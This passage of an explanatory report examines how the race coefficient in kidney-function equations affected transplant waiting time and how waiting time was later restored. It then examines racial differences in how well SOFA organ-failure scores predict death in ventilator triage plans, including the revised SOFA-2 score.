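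Dialysis limits the loss of waiting time, because waiting time starts to count when dialysis begins, whatever the patient's eGFR. A patient whose kidneys fail so suddenly that they start dialysis before qualifying by eGFR loses no waiting time because of the coefficient. The coefficient may still have done harm earlier by delaying diagnosis or referral to a specialist. Poff describes a study that recalculated Black patients' eGFR without the coefficient. Of those with chronic kidney disease, 33.4% moved to a more severe stage, but only 64 patients, or 3%, crossed the eGFR threshold of 20.

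The man's start date could also depend on his hospital. Until July 2022, network policy did not specify an equation, so one hospital could use the coefficient and another could leave it out.

### Why the equations had a race term

In the MDRD study, Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured filtration. An equation that ignored race would therefore have made Black participants' kidneys look worse than they were, and the multiplier corrected this on average. Only 197 participants, 12% of the total, were Black, but a similar difference appeared in the much larger dataset used to build the 2009 equation.

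The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. The evidence for this was thin, and HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls it a misconception and a stereotype. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested it more directly in patients with chronic kidney disease, in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. Black participants still had higher creatinine at the same measured filtration rate after the study adjusted for several influences on creatinine, including body composition and the amount of creatinine in urine.

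If muscle were the whole cause, the difference should have mostly disappeared, unless the measures of body composition were very poor. The difference persisted, so critics of the coefficient also can't dismiss it as an accident of the 1999 sample. The cause of the difference remains unknown. Poff notes that the original studies lacked data on participants' social circumstances, diet, illnesses and medicines, all of which can affect creatinine, and that their Black participants did not represent the Black population as a whole.

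The case against the coefficient holds even if racial groups differ on average. A multiplier applies a group's average correction to every member. A slight Black man's estimate was raised by the full 16%, while a White bodybuilder, whose muscles produce more creatinine, got no correction. If the equation needs to account for creatinine production, race is a crude proxy for it.

The race category is also crude. Calculators offered two options, Black and not Black, and did not account for people of mixed race or the wide genetic diversity among Black people. For the 50-year-old with a creatinine of 3.7, that choice decides whether he gains waiting time. If he has one Black parent and one White parent, no medical fact determines which option is correct. Age and sex are also rough guides to muscle, but a patient's age is at least a definite number.

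### What removing the term cost

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on race in kidney diagnosis. In September 2021 it recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt the 2021 equation. One of its reasons, quoted by Poff, was that the equation's potential adverse consequences "do not disproportionately affect any one group".

The equation's validation data suggest that this needs qualification. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimated with measured filtration in 4,050 people whose data had not been used to fit the equations, about 14% of them Black. The table gives the median error in mL per minute, and its last column gives the difference between Black and non-Black participants.

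| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 with the coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

The strongest argument for the old equation is that it came closest to giving equally ill people the same estimate regardless of race. Deleting the race coefficient widened the gap between Black participants and everyone else, and refitting the equation split the error between the two groups without closing that gap. For Black participants, the 2021 equation's typical error is about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction, so most of the loss of accuracy is in the estimates for everyone else.

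However, the old equation overestimated filtration in Black participants, so its coefficient seems to have been too large for them, even if some correction was justified. Going by the medians, a typical Black participant's true filtration was about a third of the way down from the old estimate to the one without the coefficient. For the 50-year-old, that would be just under 20, which is too close to the cut-off to say with confidence which side he belongs on. This is a rough extrapolation, since most of the participants had much healthier kidneys than a transplant candidate.

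Errors in individual patients are also much larger than the differences between groups. At least 85% of estimates from each equation fell within 30% of the measured value, so up to about one in seven was off by more than 30%. At a filtration rate of 20, a 30% error is 6 points, twice what the coefficient added to the 50-year-old's estimate.

As with oximeters, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An estimate that is too low helps a patient who is trying to qualify for a kidney. It hurts a patient whose doctor withholds a drug or lowers a dose because the kidneys look too weak, or a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney to a relative. So the 2021 equation will tend to help Black patients on the waiting list and may work against them elsewhere. The reverse applies to other patients. For example, a White man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.5 has an eGFR of 19.2 by the 2009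 equation, which is low enough to start gaining waiting time, but 20.4 by the 2021 equation, which is too high.

The network's ban permits any equation without a race variable, including the 2009 equation with its race coefficient left out. Two hospitals that both follow the rule could therefore give this man different start dates.

A blood test for cystatin C avoids much of the problem. Nearly all the body's cells produce this small protein at a fairly constant rate, so its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, estimates from cystatin C without race were about as accurate as creatinine estimates with race, and adding race did little to improve them. Inker and colleagues got their best race-free results from an equation that uses both substances. It was more accurate than the one with creatinine alone, and the gap between racial groups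 was smaller.

Cystatin C has its own sources of error, such as obesity, inflammation, smoking and steroid treatment. It also costs more than creatinine, and fewer laboratories offer it. The task force called for national efforts to make it more widely available. Laboratories moved to a creatinine equation with known errors because the task force did not want them to wait for cystatin C. For a patient whose eGFR is close to 20, the extra test seems well worth its price because the result can add a year or more of priority.

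### Giving back lost time

The ban of July 2022 applied to new estimates. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, it did nothing for Black patients already on the list, whose start dates might still reflect the coefficient. The network's board dealt with them in a separate policy. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* gives the dates: the board approved the policy on December 5, 2022, and it took effect on January 5, 2023. (Some later accounts get this wrong. A press release, Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, puts the announcement in December 2023.)

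Every kidney programme had until January 3, 2024 to review its waiting list. To regain waiting time, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American, and the hospital must find an old test result that was above 20 with the race coefficient and would have been 20 or less without race. The 50-year-old's result qualifies because his 20.8 becomes either 18.0 or 19.1. The network then moves the start of his waiting time to the date of that test.

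This can be more generous than the ordinary rule, which gives patients no waiting time before registration on the basis of eGFR. Programmes must also check candidates who registered after the coefficient was removed, who can only have lost time before they registered. Crediting that earlier time makes sense if an inflated estimate delayed the referral itself. But a White patient whose doctor was slow to refer for some other reason gets no credit.

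The main evaluation is Khazanchi and colleagues' *Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, which *JAMA Internal Medicine* published in March 2026. It covers 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, according to HealthDay (2026). Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received credit for lost waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) gives the average wait for a kidney as three to five years, so the median credit is at least a third of that wait. In the first six months of the policy, Howell found that a quarter of credits were longer than 2.8 years and the longest was 16.4 years.

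When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. Two other results suggest that the policy caused at least part of this increase. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, which do not depend on waiting time. Lyden, Miller and colleagues, in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, used national registry data to compare Black candidates with other candidates with similar characteristics and waiting times, and found that only the Black candidates' rate of deceased-donor transplants rose.

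It is less clear whether the gain lasted. According to HealthDay, the rate fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month after the initial jump. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a levelling off and reports that the overall transplant rate increased over the study period. Both could be right, because Khazanchi's team used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before the policy and another after it. The 0.10 may therefore be a change in slope, which would mean that a rising trend became flatter. By June 2025, a monthly change of 0.10 would add up to about 3 transplants per 1,000 listings, more than half of the initial jump. But the figure for all other candidates was also 0.10, so Black candidates probably kept most of their gain relative to everyone else.

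Some flattening was to be expected, because restored waiting time moves a candidate forward only once. Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy corrected a historical injustice and that this correction is now complete. Restored time does not help people who never get onto the list, and Garimella considers getting onto it the remaining challenge.

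Simple before-and-after comparisons may overstate the change. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the year before the July 2022 ban with the year after it. Black candidates' chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of registration rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But Asian candidates' chance rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, though neither the ban nor the restoration of waiting time was meant to help them. Changes in how Black candidates qualified are stronger evidence of the ban's effect. In a comparison of two-year periods, the share who qualified through dialysis fell from 63.1% to 51.7%, and the share whose laboratory results already qualified them at registration rose from 34.8% to 46.1%. One would expect this pattern if removing the coefficient let more people qualify before their kidneys failed completely, although the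 restoration of waiting time overlapped with the later period.

There is no good evidence yet that either policy saved lives. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but they also fell in every other group, and proportionally more among White and Hispanic candidates. Lyden and colleagues also saw no apparent difference in the trend between Black and non-Black candidates.

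### The candidates who got nothing

Fewer than one in three Black candidates got time back, which surprised Khazanchi. The totals above suggest slightly more than a third, so the two figures probably use different denominators. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credits, with wide variation between hospitals.

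Many of the rest had lost no waiting time, because they went straight onto dialysis. Others probably had lost time but could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital had identified as eligible. By April 2024, 109 had received credit, 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed, 35 had died or left the list, and 26 had already had a transplant.

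The rule for proof explains part of this. The hospital needs a test from the period when the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race coefficient but at or below 20 by an equation without race. For the 50-year-old, whose eGFR falls 3 points a year, that period lasts 11 months by the 2009 equation and only about six by the 2021 equation. With one blood test a year, he might have no result from that period. A patient with a regular doctor and good insurance is more likely to have one, and Schold suspects that access to care affected who benefited. The correction for race may therefore have favored patients who already had better access to care. Khazanchi suggests that hospitals' resources mattered too, since staff had to search for results that were years old and sometimes in another health system.

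The repair also depends on race, the category the network had just removed from the equations. A hospital would not review a candidate registered as White, even if a laboratory once applied the coefficient to them. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports concern that candidates of mixed ancestry could miss out. The network now requires hospitals to have a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race and searching old records. It also requires them to tell candidates, including those who registered since January 2024, whether they are eligible. Several committees of transplant professionals objected to the retrospective part because of the work involved, but the network kept it and gave hospitals until September 2026.

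It would be hard to repair the damage without using race. The coefficient applied only to patients recorded as Black, so only they could have lost waiting time because of it. Race is relevant here because it determined who got the wrong number, and that would be true even if race had no connection with kidney function. This reasoning does not show that each credit is the right size, since the patient's start date differs by months between the 2009 and 2021 equations.

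### Who gave up a place

Khazanchi's team found no significant change for candidates of other races, whose rate rose by 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings. Their rate did not have to fall when the rate for Black candidates rose, because the supply of kidneys grew. With a fixed supply, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have lowered the rate for the others by about 2.4 per 1,000, since they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. Li counted 54,621 kidney transplants in the two years after the ban, compared with 49,296 in the two years before. White patients' share of transplants fell from 42.6% to 40.0%, while the number they received rose from 20,998 to 21,843.

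Ebony Boulware concluded in a commentary on the study that better transplant care for Black patients had not harmed people of other races. That seems right for the average rates, but it can't be right for every patient, because when a candidate with restored waiting time moves ahead, someone else waits longer for a kidney. The best reply is that the person who now waits longer was ahead only because of the coefficient. That is convincing if the race-free estimate is correct, but less so for candidates whose true filtration was above 20.

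### In court

Patients have sued over the waiting time they lost. In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center*, a 2024 case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Randall, a Black man from Los Angeles, alleges that the race coefficient inflated his monthly kidney function results for years before he began to accrue waiting time in 2018. His hospital called him in for a kidney in December 2022. He says he prepared for surgery and waited 17 hours before the kidney went to another patient. He argues that with the correct start date he would have had a transplant by then.

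He received a kidney after he sued, so the judge dismissed his request for an order to change the policy. But in March 2024 she let him seek damages from UNOS, the non-profit that manages the waiting list, under a California civil rights law and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. She ruled that his allegations could support a claim if true, but did not decide whether they are true. In February 2026, Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that a judge was considering whether the case could proceed on behalf of other patients. That month a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's Title VI suit to go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

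Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. Poff likewise describes the old rules for the kidney waiting list as leaving the choice of equation to each programme. But the network set the cut-off and accepted whatever number a hospital sent, so the race coefficient affected priority even though the rule didn't mention it. For patients with primary hyperoxaluria, a rare liver disorder, one network policy did specify an equation, the six-variable MDRD, which includes race.

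Opponents of race-conscious transplant policy have challenged other measures. In July 2025 the conservative group America First Legal sued federal health agencies for records about plans to consider race in transplants, according to Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* (2025). In 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare issued a rule for a separate transplant programme. The Federalist (2026) quotes the rule's statement that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The same passage directs hospitals to the transplant network's framework for medical criteria. The rule does not clearly threaten restored waiting time, which is part of that network's policy.

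## One organ failure score, different risks of death

Creatinine also goes into SOFA, the organ failure score that most US plans would use to ration ventilators. SOFA has no race term, but the plans put patients with the same score in the same tier, which is fair only if that score means roughly the same risk of death in every group. In a study of more than 100,000 intensive care stays, Black patients with low scores died less often than White patients with low scores. Later studies differ on how large this gap is and what causes it.

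### From six organs to one total

The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine created SOFA in 1994, according to *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023). Staff score the lungs by comparing the oxygen in arterial blood with the oxygen in the air the patient breathes. They score clotting by the platelet count, the liver by bilirubin, and the circulation by blood pressure and the drugs needed to maintain it. They score the brain by the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of consciousness, and the kidneys by creatinine and urine output.

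SOFA gives 1 point for a creatinine level from 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, 2 points from 2.0, 3 from 3.5 and 4 from 5.0. The 50-year-old with a creatinine of 3.7 would therefore get 3 points for his kidneys in any emergency, even if his level had been steady for a year and he came to hospital with pneumonia. Those points describe his kidneys correctly, but they may be a poor guide to whether he will survive pneumonia, because SOFA gives the same points for kidneys that have worked badly for years as for kidneys that failed overnight.

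Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that doctors first used SOFA to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its designers were not trying to ration care. Even if a score of 6 means different risks of death for different patients, a doctor can still use the score to see whether each one is getting better or worse. A triage team compares patients with each other, so it needs a given score to mean the same risk for all of them.

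### Where three states drew the lines

Pennsylvania's top tier ends at a SOFA score of 5, New York's at 7 and Maryland's at 8. Florida recommended the same cut-offs as Pennsylvania, and Arizona the same as New York. The top tier's cut-off matters most in a severe shortage, when only that tier gets intensive care. In a mild shortage, only the bottom tier goes without, so the cut-off for that tier matters most.

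Miller and colleagues applied all three plans to 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients had 16,688 of the stays and White patients had the rest. The score used each patient's worst results from the day before admission to the day after. The median score was 4 in both groups, and the middle half of each group scored between 2 and 6.

| Plan and tier | SOFA score | White patients' stays | Black patients' stays | White deaths | Black deaths |
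|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania 1 | 0–5 | 68.0% | 66.9% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Pennsylvania 2 | 6–8 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Pennsylvania 3 | 9–11 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Pennsylvania 4 | 12 or more | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| New York 1 | 0–7 | 83.0% | 82.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| New York 2 | 8–11 | 13.1% | 13.5% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| New York 3 | 12 or more | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
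| Maryland 1 | 0–8 | 87.9% | 87.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Maryland 2 | 9–11 | 8.2% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Maryland 3 | 12–14 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Maryland 4 | 15 or more | 1.0% | 1.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

In the top tier of every plan, the death rate was 1.1 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients. This is a large relative difference because few patients in these tiers die. Among patients at the same hospital, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower than White patients' in Pennsylvania's top tier, 30% lower in New York's and 27% lower in Maryland's.

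Black patients' odds of death were not lower at every score. Among patients who scored 9 to 11, a slightly larger share of Black patients died, although this could be due to chance, and the odds were equal when patients were compared within the same hospital. In Pennsylvania's bottom tier, Black patients' odds of death were again lower, by 22%.

The main result is much smaller than any of these numbers. It is an interaction term, which compares how steeply the odds of death rise with the SOFA score for Black and White patients. Each additional point multiplied the odds by 1.39 for White patients and by about 1.36 for Black patients, a difference of about 2%. Miller and colleagues describe this as 2% lower odds of death for Black patients with equivalent SOFA scores, although it is a difference per additional point, and Mikell and colleagues repeat the figure. The differences within tiers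 better indicate what would happen in a shortage.

Missing data do not seem to explain the gap. The hospitals had no usable lung measurement for 41% of stays and no bilirubin result for 34%, and Miller and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting missing values as normal. When they kept only complete records, the gap in Pennsylvania's top tier grew to 46% lower odds of death for Black patients. The gap hardly changed when they counted each patient only once.

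### A correction of two points

Miller and colleagues then estimated how many Black patients the plans would wrongly give lower priority. They raised the SOFA limit for Black patients until the Black and White patients who qualified for treatment had about the same death rate. Raising it by two points was enough in all three plans. In Pennsylvania's top tier, Black patients would then qualify with a score of up to 7 and White patients with up to 5, and the death rates would be 4.0% and 3.8%.

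This change would move 2,601 more stays by Black patients into the top tier, or 15.6% of all Black patients' stays. The share would be 9.0% under New York's plan and 6.5% under Maryland's. In a mild shortage under Pennsylvania's plan, the correction would affect 379 stays, which is 2.3% of all Black patients' stays but more than half of the 669 in which a Black patient would have gone without treatment.

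The 15.6% figure is probably too high, because the method equalises average death rates instead of the risks of patients near the cut-off. Based on the counts behind the table, 9.4% of Black patients and 11.1% of White patients with scores of 6 or 7 died. These Black patients were still at much higher risk than the average White patient in the top tier. Adding them to that tier makes the averages match only because Black patients with very low scores died so rarely.

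A hospital trying to save the most lives instead has to know whether a Black patient who scores 6 is more likely to survive than the White patient who scores 5 and would otherwise get the ventilator. Since each point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.39, the gap between death rates of 9.4% and 11.1% equals roughly half a point. The gap within hospitals, for scores of 6 to 8, equals about three quarters of a point. Near Pennsylvania's cut-off, then, the error looks closer to one point than to two. Whether a state should ever set different limits by race is a separate question.

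Deepshikha Ashana, a co-author of that study, also led a study of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, Ashana's summary for the health policy institute Penn LDI, reports that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. Mikell and colleagues report that when Ashana's team moved Black patients who scored 6 to 8 into the top tier, the death rate among Black patients in that tier became similar to that of White patients already there. By this standard, the tiers had wrongly kept 9% of all Black patients out of the top tier, or 81% of the Black patients in lower tiers. Like Miller's estimate, this one depends on matching averages, so it may also be too high.

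Ashana's team tried two other scores. LAPS2, which relies more on laboratory results, ranked patients better than SOFA, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.68, but it had the same racial bias. Removing creatinine from SOFA reduced the bias.

### What the kidney points explain

SOFA gives a point for any organ the same weight. To test this, Miller and colleagues estimated how much each point raised the odds of death when the other organs' scores stayed the same. The last column of the table combines their estimate for White patients with the difference they found for Black patients.

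| Organ system | Odds multiplied per point, White patients | Odds multiplied per point, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| Liver | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Lungs | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Kidneys | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Circulation | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| Clotting | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Even among White patients, the same total score can mean very different risks of death. Four points for the brain multiply the odds of death by about 7, while four points for the kidneys multiply them by about 3.3.

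The risk of death added by each point showed a statistically significant racial difference for only two organ systems. A kidney point added less risk for Black patients than for White patients, and a clotting point added more. Black patients also got more of their points from the kidneys, with a median of 1 compared with 0 for White patients, and fewer from the lungs and circulation. Which of these organs the points came from would hardly matter for White patients, because kidney, lung and circulation points all carried about the same risk for them. But Black patients tended to get points from the organ whose points predicted death least well for them.

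Creatinine could cause this in two ways. Black patients tend to have higher creatinine than White patients with the same kidney function, so some of their kidney points may not reflect worse kidneys. Black patients also have long-standing kidney disease more often (20.4% had it in their records, compared with 11.9% of White patients), and points for that disease may be a poor measure of how severe a new illness is. Patients on dialysis are the clearest example, but the gap in Pennsylvania's top tier was the same size when Miller and colleagues left them out.

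Kidney points cannot fully explain the difference in death rates, because Black patients died less often than White patients even at a SOFA score of 0, which includes no kidney points.

### How much is due to age

Age may explain some of the rest, because SOFA ignores it. In Miller's data, Black patients were 57 years old on average and White patients 64 or 65. Each additional year of age raised the odds of death by about 3%, so the age difference alone would make Black patients' odds about 20% lower, compared with a gap of 35% within Pennsylvania's top tier. This comparison is rough, because the age difference within that tier may not match the overall one. Miller and colleagues still found a significant interaction between race and SOFA after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, but they did not make the same adjustment when they compared deaths within tiers.

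Hermsen and colleagues studied the effect of age in 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. In ten of the hospitals, SOFA predicted that 13% of life-support episodes in patients under 40 would end in death, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% did. The three New York tiers had an AUROC of 0.51 in these hospitals, barely better than chance (0.5). The full SOFA score had an AUROC of 0.54, and SOFA combined with age had 0.62.

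Adding age also brought the predicted death rates for Black patients closer to the actual rates, but it removed less than a third of the overestimate. In the 12 hospitals that Hermsen's team used to build the combined score, SOFA alone predicted a death rate of 23.6%, SOFA with age predicted 22.7%, and the actual rate was 20.5%. In the ten other hospitals, the figures were 13.6%, 13.4% and 12.0%.

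Miller and colleagues suggest that chronic hardship may alter the link between organ failure and death by changing the body's stress and immune responses, but they had no data to test this. Decisions to limit treatment could also matter, since slightly more Black patients than White patients were receiving full treatment (94.4% compared with 90.3%). But the interaction between race and SOFA remained when the analysis included only patients receiving full treatment, and part of the gap has no established cause.

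A plan that relies on SOFA ranks a Black patient too low if she is more likely to survive than her score implies, whatever the reason. This is true even if that is because she is 15 years younger than the White patient beside her.

### Equal shares in each tier

In a Miami study, this kind of plan seemed to show no racial bias. For *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) had medical students score 1,127 patients every day at two hospitals between May and July 2020. The plan used Pennsylvania's SOFA cut-offs and added points for illnesses that shorten life. On the day each patient scored worst, 70.3% of both Black and White patients were in the highest-priority group, and 7.7% of each were in the lowest. After adjustment for age, sex, income and other differences, the ratio of Black patients' priority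 scores to White patients' was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.12).

This result is reassuring about who would get the lowest priority, but Gershengorn and colleagues compared patients' priority, not their deaths. Suppose a plan puts 80 of 100 Black patients and 80 of 100 White patients in its top tier. If the Black patients are healthier than their scores suggest, an accurate score might put 90 of them there. The equal shares would then hide the fact that ten more Black patients should have qualified.

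Maryland's plan shows that this can happen in real data. Its top tier included 87.6% of Black patients' stays and 87.9% of White patients', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the Black patients in that tier were less likely to die. Unequal shares, such as those Riviello and colleagues found in Boston, don't prove that a score is wrong either, since one group may really be sicker. Finding out whether a score treats equally ill people alike requires comparing what happened to patients with the same score.

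AUROC does not show whether the same score means the same risk of death for different groups either. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* examined the database that Miller used and an older one. In both, SOFA's AUROC was similar for Black, White and Hispanic patients, but Black patients died less often than White patients in many score categories. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found an AUROC of 0.81 for Black patients and 0.73 for White patients in the database Miller used. SOFA can therefore rank Black patients very well against each other and still give them too low a priority compared with White patients.

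Mikell and colleagues cite a contrary result on ranking. In a study of patients on ventilators, Colorado's guideline favoured the patient with the better chance of survival 71% of the time among White patients, but only 63% among Black patients. The Colorado plan also counts chronic illnesses, so this result does not show how well SOFA alone ranks patients.

### Mixed results from COVID-19

Two Yale New Haven Health studies of largely the same COVID-19 patients from 2020 found higher scores among Black patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients had 1.49 times the odds of a score of 6 or more (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.99), after adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and several chronic diseases, including advanced kidney disease.

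The study gives three possible explanations: high creatinine unrelated to the current illness, more severe COVID-19, and later arrival at hospital. It suggests that later arrival is the more likely explanation, and that distrust caused by discrimination may have led patients to delay. Patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, did not have clearly higher scores, so poor access to care in general seemed a weaker explanation. The study describes this inference as tentative because insurance is a crude measure of poverty.

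If Black patients really were sicker, we would expect them to die at a higher rate than White patients of the same age. The other study, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, concludes that Black patients' higher scores did not lead to significantly higher mortality. In the study, 11.0% of Black patients and 14.5% of White patients died, but the White patients were older, with a median age of 75 compared with 62 for Black patients. After adjustment, Black patients had 1.09 times the odds of death of White patients, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.54.

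That adjusted figure cannot support the conclusion because it compares Black and White patients with the same SOFA score. It therefore cannot show whether higher scores came with more deaths. It suggests that patients of the same age with the same score had similar risks of death, whatever their race.

The results were in the same direction for patients who scored below 6. Before adjustment, Black patients' odds of death were 47% lower than White patients', a larger gap than in Miller's top tier. After adjustment for age, sex, language, insurance and other illnesses, their odds were 17% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These characteristics seem to explain the gap at Yale, whereas age explained only a small part of the gap in Hermsen's hospitals. The Yale estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate remaining difference.

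COVID-19 may also behave differently from the mixture of illnesses in Miller's data. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found no significant difference in survival between Black and White COVID-19 patients at scores of 3 or more. Mikell and colleagues describe a simulation in which Black patients had below-average survival when ventilators were allocated by SOFA score alone, but not when they were allocated by lottery. Treating the youngest first saved more lives than either method. It also gave Black patients better survival than the lottery, probably because Black patients with severe COVID-19 were younger.

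### A revised score

In October 2025, an international group published SOFA-2, the first update to the score in about 30 years. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, used 3.34 million patient records from nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the maximum score of 24, but changes many thresholds and adds newer treatments. The AUROC for death in intensive care rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Its stated purpose, like the original's, is to describe organ dysfunction.

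With the new lung score, staff can use a pulse oximeter when they have no arterial blood sample. According to *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited*, they divide the oximeter's oxygen saturation reading (SpO2) by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a result of 300 or less earns at least 1 point. If a patient breathing 30% oxygen has a true saturation of 90%, an accurate reading gives 90 / 0.30 = 300, which earns 1 point. But if the oximeter reads 91%, the result is 303 and the patient gets no points.

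In triage by SOFA-2, the oximeter error would help patients with darker skin, because a lower score means higher priority. The creatinine error raises the score instead, but the two will not reliably cancel out. A Black patient with kidney disease and healthy lungs gets only the extra kidney points, while one with pneumonia and healthy kidneys may only lose a lung point. Outside triage, the lost point could make a patient who needs help look well. The oximeter error does not explain Miller's result, since the gap in Pennsylvania's top tier was about the same among patients whose oxygen was measured in arterial blood.

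SOFA-2 still uses creatinine. It also gives patients on long-term dialysis a fixed kidney score instead of relying on local judgement, as *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis* explains. This makes scores more consistent between hospitals. But if dialysis brings the maximum of 4 points, a patient whose condition has been stable for years can have only one more point and still be in Pennsylvania's top tier. In Miller's data, 7.1% of Black patients' stays involved dialysis, compared with 2.3% of White patients'.

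The developers did not check how SOFA-2 performs in different demographic groups. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, using 64,015 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. They fitted predicted risks to all patients together and then looked for errors in each group. In the last column of the table, 1 means the odds of death matched the prediction, and a higher number means more patients died than SOFA-2 predicted.

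| Group | AUROC | Died in intensive care | Actual odds of death relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–44 | 0.85 | 4.1% | 0.64 |
| Aged 75 or over | 0.72 | 10.1% | 1.48 |
| Men | 0.77 | 7.0% | 0.91 |
| Women | 0.77 | 7.4% | 1.13 |
| White | 0.77 | 6.0% | 0.84 |
| Black | 0.79 | 6.0% | 0.90 |
| Race unknown | 0.74 | 14.1% | 1.92 |

AUROC did not differ significantly by recorded race. The last column, which is more relevant to Miller's finding, does not show the same gap. SOFA-2 slightly overpredicted deaths among both Black and White patients, and if anything the error was larger for White patients. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and Ellen and colleagues did not compare deaths within triage tiers.

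The comparison is less certain because some patients' race was unknown. These patients were 14.3% of the total but 28% of the deaths, so recording everyone's race could have changed the results for Black and White patients in either direction. Some of these patients may have been too ill on arrival for staff to complete their records. An audit that drops incomplete records would therefore leave out many of the patients at highest risk and some of the score's worst errors.

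Among patients with complete records, death rates at the same score differed most by age. At a SOFA-2 score of 10, 19.3% of patients aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over. The score was also slightly worse at ranking risk among patients who did not speak English, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.77. Language barriers may have affected how well staff could assess or document these patients' condition, but the study did not test this.

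### What states have changed

SOFA was still central to most state plans in May 2025, according to Hermsen and colleagues. The changes they describe concern age, which many states removed from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Removing age prevents a plan from openly counting it against a patient, but it discards a strong predictor of survival and leaves SOFA's overestimate of younger patients' risk of death uncorrected. Mikell and colleagues want binding federal rules on racial equity in triage, and note that without such rules each state can decide whether to act.

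States that adopt SOFA-2 will also have to reconsider their cut-offs. A patient without breathing support whose ratio of arterial oxygen to inhaled oxygen is 250 gets 2 lung points under the original score but 1 under SOFA-2. With 4 points from other organs, that patient would move from Pennsylvania's second tier to its top tier without any change in health.

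## Scores that predict the wrong thing

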